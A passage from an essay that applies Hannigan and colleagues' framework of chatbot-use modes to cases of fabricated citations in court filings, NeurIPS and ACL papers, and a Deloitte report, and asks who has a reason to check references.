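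| Unimportant | Hard | Augmented | Brainstorming | Ignorance |
| Unimportant | Easy | Autonomous | Answering routine customer questions | Black boxing |

Miscalibration means trusting the chatbot too much or too little. Hannigan and colleagues suggest keeping a record of how often its answers are right. Routinisation means people stop paying attention because the work usually goes well, and the remedy is to do some of it by hand occasionally.

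Ignorance means overlooking the possible benefits or harms of a chatbot's output. For example, a manager might dismiss a good idea because it came from a chatbot. Hiding the source can prevent this. Black boxing means not understanding the system well enough to know its limits, so users should learn how their chatbot works.

The court cases fit the automated mode because it is crucial that a cited decision exists, and anyone with access to court records can look it up. Lawyers should therefore check every citation before filing, and routinisation may explain why some don't. But the framework gives no reason to expect so many failures when checking is easy and worthwhile.

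The conferences are harder to place in the framework. References are easy to check, but the NeurIPS board and the ACL chairs disagreed about how much a false one matters. An author who regards citations as a formality would put them in the autonomous mode, while a reader who wants to follow them up would put them in the automated mode. Under the framework, the person using the chatbot chooses the mode, and that person may have the least to lose from an error.

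Deloitte's report belongs in two modes at once. Its references were easy to check, but a client can't easily tell whether a consultant's analysis is sound. The best reason to take a false reference seriously, even if nothing depends on it, is that authors who were careless with something easy to check may also have been careless with the analysis. This reasoning is weaker for a paper whose main result readers can verify independently, such as a proof that a computer has checked.

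Hannigan and colleagues illustrate the modes with examples but don't test whether people who use the framework make fewer mistakes. The framework is still useful for deciding how carefully to check the text, if the user wants to avoid errors.

### Who has a reason to check?

The two questions don't address who bears the consequences of a mistake. A false reference, like workslop, does its author no harm unless someone notices, while readers waste time looking for a paper that was never written. The New York judge shifted the burden to the lawyer by making the lawyer pay the people who had found the fakes. Deloitte's refund shifted only part of the burden, since the firm kept more than three quarters of its fee.

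They also leave out whether anyone will read the text. Anyone could have found the false citations at NeurIPS by searching for the titles, but reviewers have many papers to assess and gain little from checking a bibliography. The doctor's funder may not read the references at all.

In court, the other side can win by finding a false citation, and people outside court sometimes have similar motives. Hannigan and colleagues report that the accounting firm KPMG complained to the Australian Senate in 2023 about a document, written with Google's chatbot Bard, that accused companies of taking part in scandals that never happened. GPTZero had a product to advertise, though it was not an opponent of the NeurIPS authors.

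An institution may have reasons not to look for fabricated text. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* describes a 2024 study that found elite Chinese universities quietly tolerated research misconduct as long as researchers delivered results. One dean quoted a proverb: "Where the water is too clean, there are no fish." A conference that revokes papers admits that its reviewers missed something, as does a government that withdraws a report.

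If opponents matter as much as these cases suggest, false citations should go undetected more often in filings that nobody contests. Charlotin's database can't show whether they do, because it contains only false citations that courts caught. Researchers could test this by running a reference checker on a random sample of contested and uncontested filings.

Automatic checks reduce the need for a motivated opponent, but they mainly establish whether a source exists. An author who knows that a program will look up every title can have a model supply real papers that have nothing to do with the claim. NeurIPS and ACL require references to be appropriate or relevant as well as real, but relevance is much harder to check than existence. One commenter on Gelman's blog would rather that authors who don't check their references cite invented papers than irrelevant real ones, because readers find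 out sooner that the reference doesn't support the claim.
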